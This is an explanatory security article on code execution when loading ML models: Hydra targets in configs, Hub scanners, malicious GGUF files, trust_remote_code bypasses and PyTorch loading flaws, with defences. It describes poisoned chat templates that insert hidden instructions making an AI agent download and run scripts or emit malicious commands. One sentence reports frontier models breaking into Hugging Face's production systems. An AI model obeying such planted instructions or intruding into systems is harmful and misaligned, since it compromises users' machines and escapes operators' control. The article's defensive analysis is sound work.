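According to Unit 42, in January 2026 the Hub listed the names in pickle files but not those in the metadata passed to Hydra. It also didn't flag safetensors or NeMo files as potentially unsafe. A notice on models whose metadata names Python objects would have been more useful than a warning on every safetensors file, which users would soon have ignored because most of these files name no such objects.

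According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, as of July 2026 the Hub scans every file in a repository whenever somebody changes the repository, and gives each file an "ok" or "infected" badge. If the scan finds any unsafe file, the Hub displays a warning. A file without a badge is not necessarily clean, because its scan may be waiting or running, or may have failed. Scans can take a few minutes, and a program that automatically loads the newest version of a model might not wait for the result.

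Several outside companies run their own checks. ClamAV, the antivirus program behind the badges, did not originally cover pickle attacks, but its developer, Cisco, has since extended it to detect them in common model files. Guardian, from the security company Protect AI, scans all public repositories, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. By 1 April 2025 it had examined 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*. Hugging Face has observed that code in a model file is not always malicious, so the scanner from JFrog, another security company, analyses the code before judging it. VirusTotal (2025), a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus programs, announced in October 2025 that its results would also appear on the Hub's file pages.

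Using more scanners raises the chance that one will catch an attack, but they can all miss the same one. In November 2026, JFrog found two models on the Hugging Face Hub that stole passwords and keys. Their `config.json` files directed the loader to the attacker's Python code, which ran if the user had allowed remote code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that one model had no weights, so there was no pickle file to scan, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled the account's repositories the same day.

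Nvidia, which makes NeMo, may soon own the Hugging Face Hub. Its chief executive, Huang (2026), announced on 3 September in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. On 4 December, Nvidia was still aiming to close the deal in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

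### Scanning for Hydra targets

A basic scan of the settings is easy to write. This Python function prints every target in a configuration, however deeply nested, and calls none of them:

```python
def list_targets(value):
    if isinstance(value, dict):
        if "_target_" in value:
            print(value["_target_"])
        for item in value.values():
            list_targets(item)
    elif isinstance(value, list):
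        for item in value:
            list_targets(item)
```

If a user parses Moirai's `config.json` and passes the result to this function, the function prints five names, all of them Uni2TS classes. A genuine NeMo model can produce a longer list. Targets alone therefore don't show that a model is poisoned, and a scanner that flagged every target would flag every Moirai model that Salesforce has published in this form.

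Protect AI's *Understanding Model Threats*, a catalogue of the dangers its scanner reports, has an entry for models with malicious Hydra targets. Protect AI, which Palo Alto Networks bought in 2025, flags a model under this entry if the model's framework stores metadata as YAML or JSON, the metadata includes Hydra targets, and those targets contain potentially malicious code that runs when the model is loaded. The entry names NeMo and FlexTok as examples. A second entry has almost the same wording but calls the code potentially "suspicious" instead. Protect AI doesn't explain in either entry how it distinguishes suspicious code from malicious code.

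Some cases are easy to grade and others are not. Suppose that a scanner finds one of these targets in the setting that describes Moirai's probability distribution:

| Target | What a scanner can conclude |
|---|---|
| `uni2ts.distribution.log_normal.LogNormalOutput` | Expected, since genuine Moirai models use this class |
| `math.sqrt` | Harmless in itself, but suspicious because a square root is not a distribution |
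| `our_lab.distributions.SkewedOutput` (imaginary) | Unclear, since it could be a researcher's legitimate extension or something else under an innocent name |

A blocklist would pass all three, but an allowlist for Moirai would pass only the first and would flag the researcher's extension along with any real attack. Somebody would also have to keep a separate list for each library and update it when its developers added a class.

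The loading library can make this judgement more reliably than an outside scanner, because it can examine the object behind a name, as NeMo does. A scanner would need the same packages in the same versions to do this, and importing them would run their code. A scanner that compares only the text of the name has the same weakness as Hydra's first blocklist. Scanners are still useful for finding attacks before anyone loads the model, and for people whose library has no check.

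Palo Alto Networks sells a scanner, Prisma AIRS, and credits it with discovering the flaws in the three libraries. Unit 42 writes that the scanner can identify models that exploit these flaws and can extract the attacker's code from them. Unit 42 gives no figures for how many such models the scanner misses or how many harmless ones it flags.

### Five malicious models in a search of the whole Hub

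On 26 November 2026, a researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models. Düzgün (2026) published the results for Malspark, a security project, in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. All five were in GGUF, a format that combines weights and metadata in one file and that people often use to run language models on their own computers. They had 2,428 downloads by the following day. The "victims" in the title are downloads, not people.

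The attackers used two parts of the file and left the weights unchanged. One is the chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. It can add text that never appears in the chat window. In three of the models, from an account called timdedid, the template could insert a false instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. This was dangerous only if the user had given the agent command-line access.

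The other two models, from an account called Mir2k, accounted for about 80 per cent of the downloads. After the weights in each file, the attacker had added a Windows program for spying on and controlling a computer. Programs that run GGUF models never read that part. The template contained an instruction for the model to begin its answers with a command that, if the user copied and ran it, would extract and start the hidden program. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that neither antivirus software nor pickle scanners flagged the live files.

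Safetensors would have prevented the half of the Mir2k attack that relied on extra bytes after the weights, because its loader rejects files that contain them. The other half relied on an altered chat template and would still have worked, because models in safetensors format also come with chat templates, usually in a separate settings file, and an attacker can alter those just as easily.

None of this is evidence that anyone exploited NeMo, Uni2TS or FlexTok. The three libraries' vulnerable loading functions read formats other than GGUF, and the attacks don't use Hydra. Loading one of the five models did not run the attacker's program; a person or an agent had to run a command afterwards. The scan also doesn't show that the three libraries were safe from attack, because Düzgün's tool for GGUF files looks for poisoned templates and hidden bytes, not for Hydra targets in NeMo archives.

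The more general link to the metadata flaws is that attackers have begun to use parts of a model that users and scanners tend to regard as harmless. A chat template resembles a Hydra target in that genuine models need one too. The scan also shows that a search on this scale is practical. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports 226,310 GGUF repositories with 2.56 petabytes of weights, and ThreatRoundup reports that Düzgün analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them. Someone could probably search the Hub's public settings files for unexpected Hydra targets in the same way.

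Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. That day, Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found one of the files still available from Ollama, another model distribution service, with 173 downloads. Cornelißen recognised it without downloading it because its SHA-256 value, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, matched that of the known file. Changing a single byte produces a different fingerprint, so this check can find exact copies of a known malicious file but not new versions of it.

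### Updating the library

The most direct defence is to install a patched version of the library, which rejects unexpected targets wherever the model came from. This is more dependable than any defence based on judging the model, because the user doesn't have to notice anything suspicious.

One computer can hold several separate Python installations, and updating one doesn't change the others. Companies often keep container images, which are stored copies of a program with everything it needs, and one from early 2025 will contain the old library until somebody rebuilds the image. Protect AI advises people to keep track of the third-party libraries that load their models. This is especially worthwhile for Hydra, because many users received it along with other software without choosing to install it.

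Updating a library fixes only the known vulnerability in that library. It does not protect users of another library that passes unchecked settings to Hydra, or users who have turned off PyTorch's restriction on pickle files.

### Fixing the exact revision

Each time somebody changes a repository on the Hub, the new version receives its own identifier, a long string of letters and digits. Loading functions that use Hugging Face's software generally let the user request one version:

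```python
model = ForecastModel.from_pretrained(
    "example-lab/forecaster",
    revision="<full identifier of the version you checked>",
)
```

Without the last argument, the program uses the newest version. A branch name such as `main` gives no protection either, because it also refers to the newest version. If a library has no such option, the user can download the chosen version by hand and keep loading that copy.

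Fixing a revision protects users from an attacker who changes a model after they have examined it, for example with a publisher's stolen password. It should also protect them from a stranger who registers an abandoned account name, since the stranger's new repository would not contain the requested revision and loading would fail. The Mir2k models' chat templates were harmless when the files first appeared, and the attacker replaced them on 26 November. Anyone who had fixed an earlier revision would have kept the harmless template, but the file already contained the hidden Windows program, so users have to check a revision before fixing it.

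### Checking the publisher

Checking the account name carefully stops the simplest attack, in which a stranger uploads an altered copy of a model. A model's popularity is a poor substitute for this check. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) identified a malicious repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. It was then among the Hub's top trending repositories and had over 200,000 downloads. The attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and included a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows. The visible difference was the account name, Open-OSS. A user could have found the real model by following a link from OpenAI's own website.

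Publishers can also sign their changes with a private cryptographic key. Hugging Face points out that a signature guarantees where a file came from but not that it is safe. Signing helps most when an attacker has a publisher's password but not the key, because the attacker's changes would lack the usual signature. It can't help if the publisher is dishonest or has unknowingly built on someone else's poisoned model.

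### Loading the model in isolation

Unlike the other defences, isolation is meant to limit the damage once the attacker's code runs. The user loads the model in a container or a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer inside the real one, with access to as little as possible that the code could steal or damage. A virtual machine usually isolates the code more strongly than a container, because a container shares the core of the host's operating system.

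The isolated environment should contain no credentials, and no shared folders except those the model needs. Programs often receive passwords and access keys through environment variables, which are settings that any code in the same program can read. The malicious models that JFrog found in November 2026 collected these variables.

Users can download the files, disconnect the environment from the network and then load the model, which prevents malicious code from sending data out or fetching more programs. Allowing connections only to Hugging Face is not enough, because the attacker JFrog described sent the stolen data to a repository there. For servers that must stay connected, ThreatRoundup recommends allowing downloads from Hugging Face but blocking uploads to it.

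Isolation wouldn't have stopped a user from copying the Mir2k command out of the chat and running it on the real computer. ThreatRoundup notes that the Mir2k program checked whether it was running in a test environment. Malicious software often uses such a check to stay inactive while being observed. A model that behaves well in isolation may therefore behave differently elsewhere, so a user who doesn't trust its source should keep it isolated.

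## Other cases in which loading a model or configuration ran code

Unit 42 ended its account of NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok by arguing that the newer file formats may be secure on their own, but there is "a very large attack surface in the code that consumes them". Flaws published since then support this claim, although few of them involve Hydra or anything like it. More often, without the user's consent, a library ran Python code that came with a model. Many other flaws were familiar problems with pickle files, from which we can learn little about safe formats.

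### What the count of Hydra users leaves open

The claim rests on figures from October 2025, when almost 50 of over a hundred libraries used Hydra "in some manner". Unit 42 does not say how many of the 50 pass untrusted settings to `instantiate()`, or how many it checked. The three known cases are about 6 per cent of 50, a figure best read as a minimum.

The count may also miss libraries that do the same thing without Hydra, such as torchtune, which has its own version of `instantiate()`. The number of libraries at risk could therefore be far below 50 or, in principle, above it.

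Unit 42 also cites JFrog researchers, who found flaws in applications that use the safe formats. Those flaws involved older techniques, such as path traversal and cross-site scripting, which runs an attacker's text as code in somebody else's web browser. They are evidence that software around a safe format can be unsafe, but they don't involve names stored in settings.

### Settings that name something to call

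Vocos, which turns a compact description of sound into audio, is the closest match to the three libraries. Its CVE appeared on 25 August 2026, four days after Hydra's. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-79784* (2026), an entry in a Croatian vulnerability database, Vocos takes a dotted name from a configuration file, imports the object it refers to and calls it with arguments from the same file. It has no allowlist, and its loading function can download the file from any Hugging Face repository the user names. The entry doesn't list a range of affected versions or a fix.

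Vocos has the same flaw as the three libraries, with the same cause, but it does the lookup in its own code instead of through Hydra, so a new version of Hydra can't fix it. As with NeMo, recent versions of PyTorch restrict what the weights file can do, but the settings file has no such protection. The flaw in Vocos has a severity score of 8.8. NeMo and Uni2TS would have received the same score if analysts had counted the user's part in a network attack.

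Kedro, a toolbox for building data-science programs, could run code through its logging configuration. Python's standard logging module lets a special key in the configuration name any callable. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-35171* (2026), Kedro before version 1.3.0 took the configuration's location from an environment variable and loaded the file without checking it. A callable named in the file ran when the program started. Kedro now rejects any logging configuration that contains the key, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-30019 · Pypi · Kedro* (2026). Rejecting the key is simpler than keeping an allowlist, but it works only because Kedro can do without the feature. Uni2TS could not have banned targets altogether, since every Moirai model needs them.

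In Kedro, as in Hydra, the flaw was that a name in a configuration became a function call. But a logging configuration does not normally arrive with a downloaded model, so an attacker would first have to change the environment variable or the file it points to. Positive Technologies lists a score of 9.8, which seems too high for most installations because it assumes that an attacker can do this over a network without any access or help.

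### Models that bring their own code

The `trust_remote_code` setting is supposed to keep a model's own Python code from running without the user's consent, but in several cases it failed to do so. As with Hydra, loading a model ran a stranger's code, but the cause was usually different. The attacker did not need a function that turns names into calls, because the library already had a way to run a model's code and used it without first getting the user's consent.

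NeMo's developers switched the safeguard off themselves. In *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise*, a report for the security company Cato Networks, Cherny (2026) found that several of NeMo's functions for importing Hugging Face models had `trust_remote_code=True` written into their code, so users were never asked for consent. Cherny reported this in September 2025, a month after Nvidia had published the metadata flaw, and Nvidia disclosed it in February 2026 as CVE-2025-33236. OSV's *CVE-2025-33236* (2026) lists all versions before 2.6.1 as affected. The official description mentions only "malicious data" that could cause code injection, so an administrator could not tell from it that NeMo had skipped asking users for consent.

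OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2522* (2026) records the same mistake in one of the training scripts of InstructLab, a tool for adapting language models. The InstructLab flaw has a severity score of 8.8. NeMo's score is lower, at 7.8, because Nvidia again assumed a local attacker with an account on the victim's computer.

### Checks in the wrong place

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images and other media, did ask for consent, but at the wrong moment. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, published by the security company Zafran on 27 July, described a set of flaws that let a model's code run without the user's agreement. They have three CVE numbers. The library checked for consent while downloading a model and loaded the code in a later step, so the code could run whenever the two steps disagreed about what the model contained. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face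 Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, summarises how this happened:

- In CVE-2026-44827 (score 8.8), the check and the loader worked out differently which code file to look for, so the loader could find one that the check had missed.
- In CVE-2026-45804 (7.5), the model's configuration could change between the check and the loading. The gap was about 0.3 seconds and existed only the first time a user downloaded the model.
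- CVE-2026-44513 (8.8) covers three variants. In one of them, the user loaded a copy already on the disk and the library skipped the check entirely.

GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Diffusers package* (2026) explains the last of these. The check was part of the download function, so any route that avoided the download also skipped the check. Version 0.38.0, which Hugging Face released on 1 May 2026, about six weeks after Zafran's first report, moved the check to the step that loads the code. Users who had pinned an exact revision should have been safe from the flaw that depended on timing, because a pinned revision's configuration can't change.

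Diffusers has about seven million downloads a month. Mascellino also connects the findings to a break-in earlier in July, when OpenAI's frontier models got into Hugging Face's production systems through code that processes datasets. According to Zafran, the weakness in both cases was that software treated a repository's contents as passive data when they could lead to code execution. This extends Unit 42's argument from models to datasets.

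### Three flaws in Transformers

Transformers matters more to Unit 42's claim than any other library here, because Unit 42's example of safe practice was Hugging Face's core libraries, which take only simple values from `config.json`. CVE-2026-4372 showed that a simple value can be enough to run code. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an internal field in `config.json` could name another repository on the Hub, and Transformers would download Python code from there and run it. VPN Central's *Hugging Face Transformers RCE Flaw Can Run Code Through Malicious Model Configs* traces this to the library's support for kernels, small routines that speed up a model's calculations.

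The code ran even if the user had set `trust_remote_code=False`, as SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reported on 4 June. INCIBE lists all Transformers versions before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security, which disclosed the flaw, gives a narrower range of 4.56.0 through the last 5.2 release, according to Tarre's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026).

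This flaw is closer to the Hydra one than the other failures of consent are, because a string in the settings selected the code. But this string specified where to fetch new code, whereas a Hydra target names something already installed on the victim's computer. Transformers therefore needed to restrict which repositories it would accept, or ask the user before fetching anything, and a list of permitted Python functions would not have been the natural repair.

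The second flaw, CVE-2026-5241, affected LightGlue, a model that finds matching points in two images. A LightGlue model can contain a second model, which Transformers loads separately. NVD's *CVE-2026-5241* describes how, when loading the second model, the library read the value of `trust_remote_code` from the downloaded `config.json` and let it override the user's choice. The downloaded file could therefore allow remote code that the user had not. Hydra's rule that an allowlist must never come from the configuration it restricts addresses the same mistake. Checkmarx's *Inclusion of Functionality from Untrusted Control Sphere* lists versions before 5.5.0 as affected, so updating to 5.3.0 for the first flaw was not enough for people who used LightGlue.

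The third case is described in CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), a notice of 1 September from a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which covers Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1. When a user loaded a model with its own code for generating text, Transformers saved that code to the user's disk before asking for consent to run it. If the user refused, the code didn't run, but the file stayed on disk. CERT/CC warns that a later load of a trusted model might pick up the leftover file if both models use the same storage folder, but it does not report that anyone has exploited this.

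Hugging Face had not supplied a fix or a statement when CERT/CC published. CERT/CC advises people to avoid using `load_custom_generate()` with untrusted models, and to check or empty `~/.cache/huggingface/modules` periodically. It also asks developers to obtain consent before fetching any code. This advice is compatible with the repair to Diffusers, where Hugging Face moved the check from the download to a later step. The check just before the code runs is the one that prevents an attack, but an earlier check also keeps unwanted files off the disk.

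### More pickle problems in NeMo

Most of the other flaws that Nvidia has fixed in NeMo since August 2025 belong to the class CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data. Users who updated to version 2.3.2 because of the metadata flaw have needed at least four more updates:

| Fixed in NeMo version | Published | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5.3 | December 2025 | CVE-2025-33226 (deserialization), CVE-2025-33212 |
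| 2.6.1 | February 2026 | CVE-2025-33245 (deserialization), CVE-2025-33236 (consent) |
| 2.6.2 | March 2026 | CVE-2026-24157 (deserialization when loading checkpoints) |
| 2.7.3 | June 2026 | CVE-2026-24228 (deserialization), CVE-2026-24155 (code injection), CVE-2026-24252 (operating system commands) |

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33226* (2025) and NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) give the details for December, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33245* (2026) gives some of those for February. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24157* (2026) covers the March flaw, and the UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates-NVIDIA NeMo Framework* (2026) covers the three from June. All the listed scores are 7.8 except that of CVE-2025-33245, which is 8.0.

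Zero Day Initiative published two further advisories on NeMo's handling of checkpoints on 15 July 2026. Researchers had reported both problems to Nvidia on 5 February. One advisory links to the same Nvidia bulletin that GitLab's *CVE-2026-24157* (2026) cites for the March flaw, so it probably describes a flaw that Nvidia had repaired months earlier. The other links only to a page of acknowledgements, which makes it harder to match with a CVE. A count of NeMo's flaws based on advisories could therefore include some of them twice.

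Like the metadata flaw, these flaws let code run when a model or configuration is loaded, but they don't involve Hydra or a safe format. They show how hard it is to remove unsafe loading from a large library. In MONAI, a toolkit for medical images, the developers had turned on PyTorch's weights-only restriction in one place, but other parts of the library still loaded files unsafely, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-58756* (2025). The flaw affects versions up to and including 1.5.0.

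Nvidia also fixed unsafe loading in two other libraries, Transformers4Rec and NVTabular (Zero Day Initiative, *NVIDIA Transformers4Rec Model.load Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, 2026; *NVIDIA NVTabular Pickle File Parsing Deserialization of Untrusted Data*, 2026). Researchers reported the Transformers4Rec flaw on 6 January, and the advisory appeared in June. The NVTabular advisory followed in July.

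Another NeMo entry, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2673* (2026), describes an attacker "convincing a user to load a maliciously crafted file", but its score of 7.8, like the metadata flaw's, does not account for the user having to load the file.

### When a developer rejects the report

Counts of known flaws also depend on what developers accept as a flaw. Besides the problem in NeMo, Cherny reported one in PyTorch's weights-only loading. A saved file records each array's size along with its data. PyTorch relied on the recorded size without checking it against the data, so a false size could let a program read and write memory outside the array, even with the weights-only restriction on. Cherny reported this to Meta's PyTorch security team on 23 December 2025, and Meta closed the report as out of scope on 29 January 2026.

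PyTorch's *Security Policy*, in the copy distributed with version 2.6.0, partly supports both sides. It states that "Pytorch models are programs" and that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. It adds that none of the topics in its section on secure use count as vulnerabilities in PyTorch. But the same section recommends weights-only loading and calls it "secure to our knowledge", so a user who follows that advice has good reason to expect it to work.

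PyTorch's developers have in practice treated failures of the restriction as vulnerabilities. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) records one from April 2025, with a severity score of 9.3, that allowed remote code execution in version 2.5.1 and earlier. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw and turned the restriction on by default. Before that release, users who had turned the restriction on themselves did not have reliable protection.

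The decision on Cherny's report is even stranger because GitHub's advisory database had published the memory flaw that PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed two days before the decision. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) reproduces the advisory, which credits another researcher, Ji'an Zhou, and lists a mismatch between the stated size and the actual data among the causes. That closely matches Cherny's description. The two researchers probably found the same or nearly the same mistake, in which case version 2.10.0 protects users from both. Cherny's article, from the end of April, doesn't mention that version and tells readers to watch for patches. If the reports did overlap, it would have been more natural for Meta to close Cherny's as a duplicate than as out of scope.

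Hugging Face has had a similar dispute over Transformers, whose HuBERT conversion function used text from a checkpoint to execute Python code. Zero Day Initiative submitted its report on the function on 14 October 2025. Hugging Face rejected the report on 12 November, and Zero Day Initiative published it on 18 December as a "0-day", a flaw made public before the developer has fixed it. It also published *(0Day) Hugging Face Diffusers CogView4 Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025) that day, about unsafe loading of checkpoints in Diffusers.

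Developers have a reasonable argument for limiting what they treat as a vulnerability. A program that runs code on request is not faulty because somebody requests harmful code, and the same reasoning appears in Hydra's documentation for `instantiate()`. A better test is what the software led its users to expect. `trust_remote_code=False` and `weights_only=True` exist to prevent code from running, so a way to bypass either is a vulnerability regardless of any general policy on untrusted models. By this test, Cherny's PyTorch report was in scope. The conversion function is a less clear case because it offered no such setting, but few people would expect converting a file to run code hidden in it.

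Developers' decisions about whether to assign CVEs also affect how large the attack surface appears. Nvidia assigned one to NeMo for running code without user consent, so people searching for flaws in NeMo can find it, but a survey that relied on CVE numbers could miss FlexTok.
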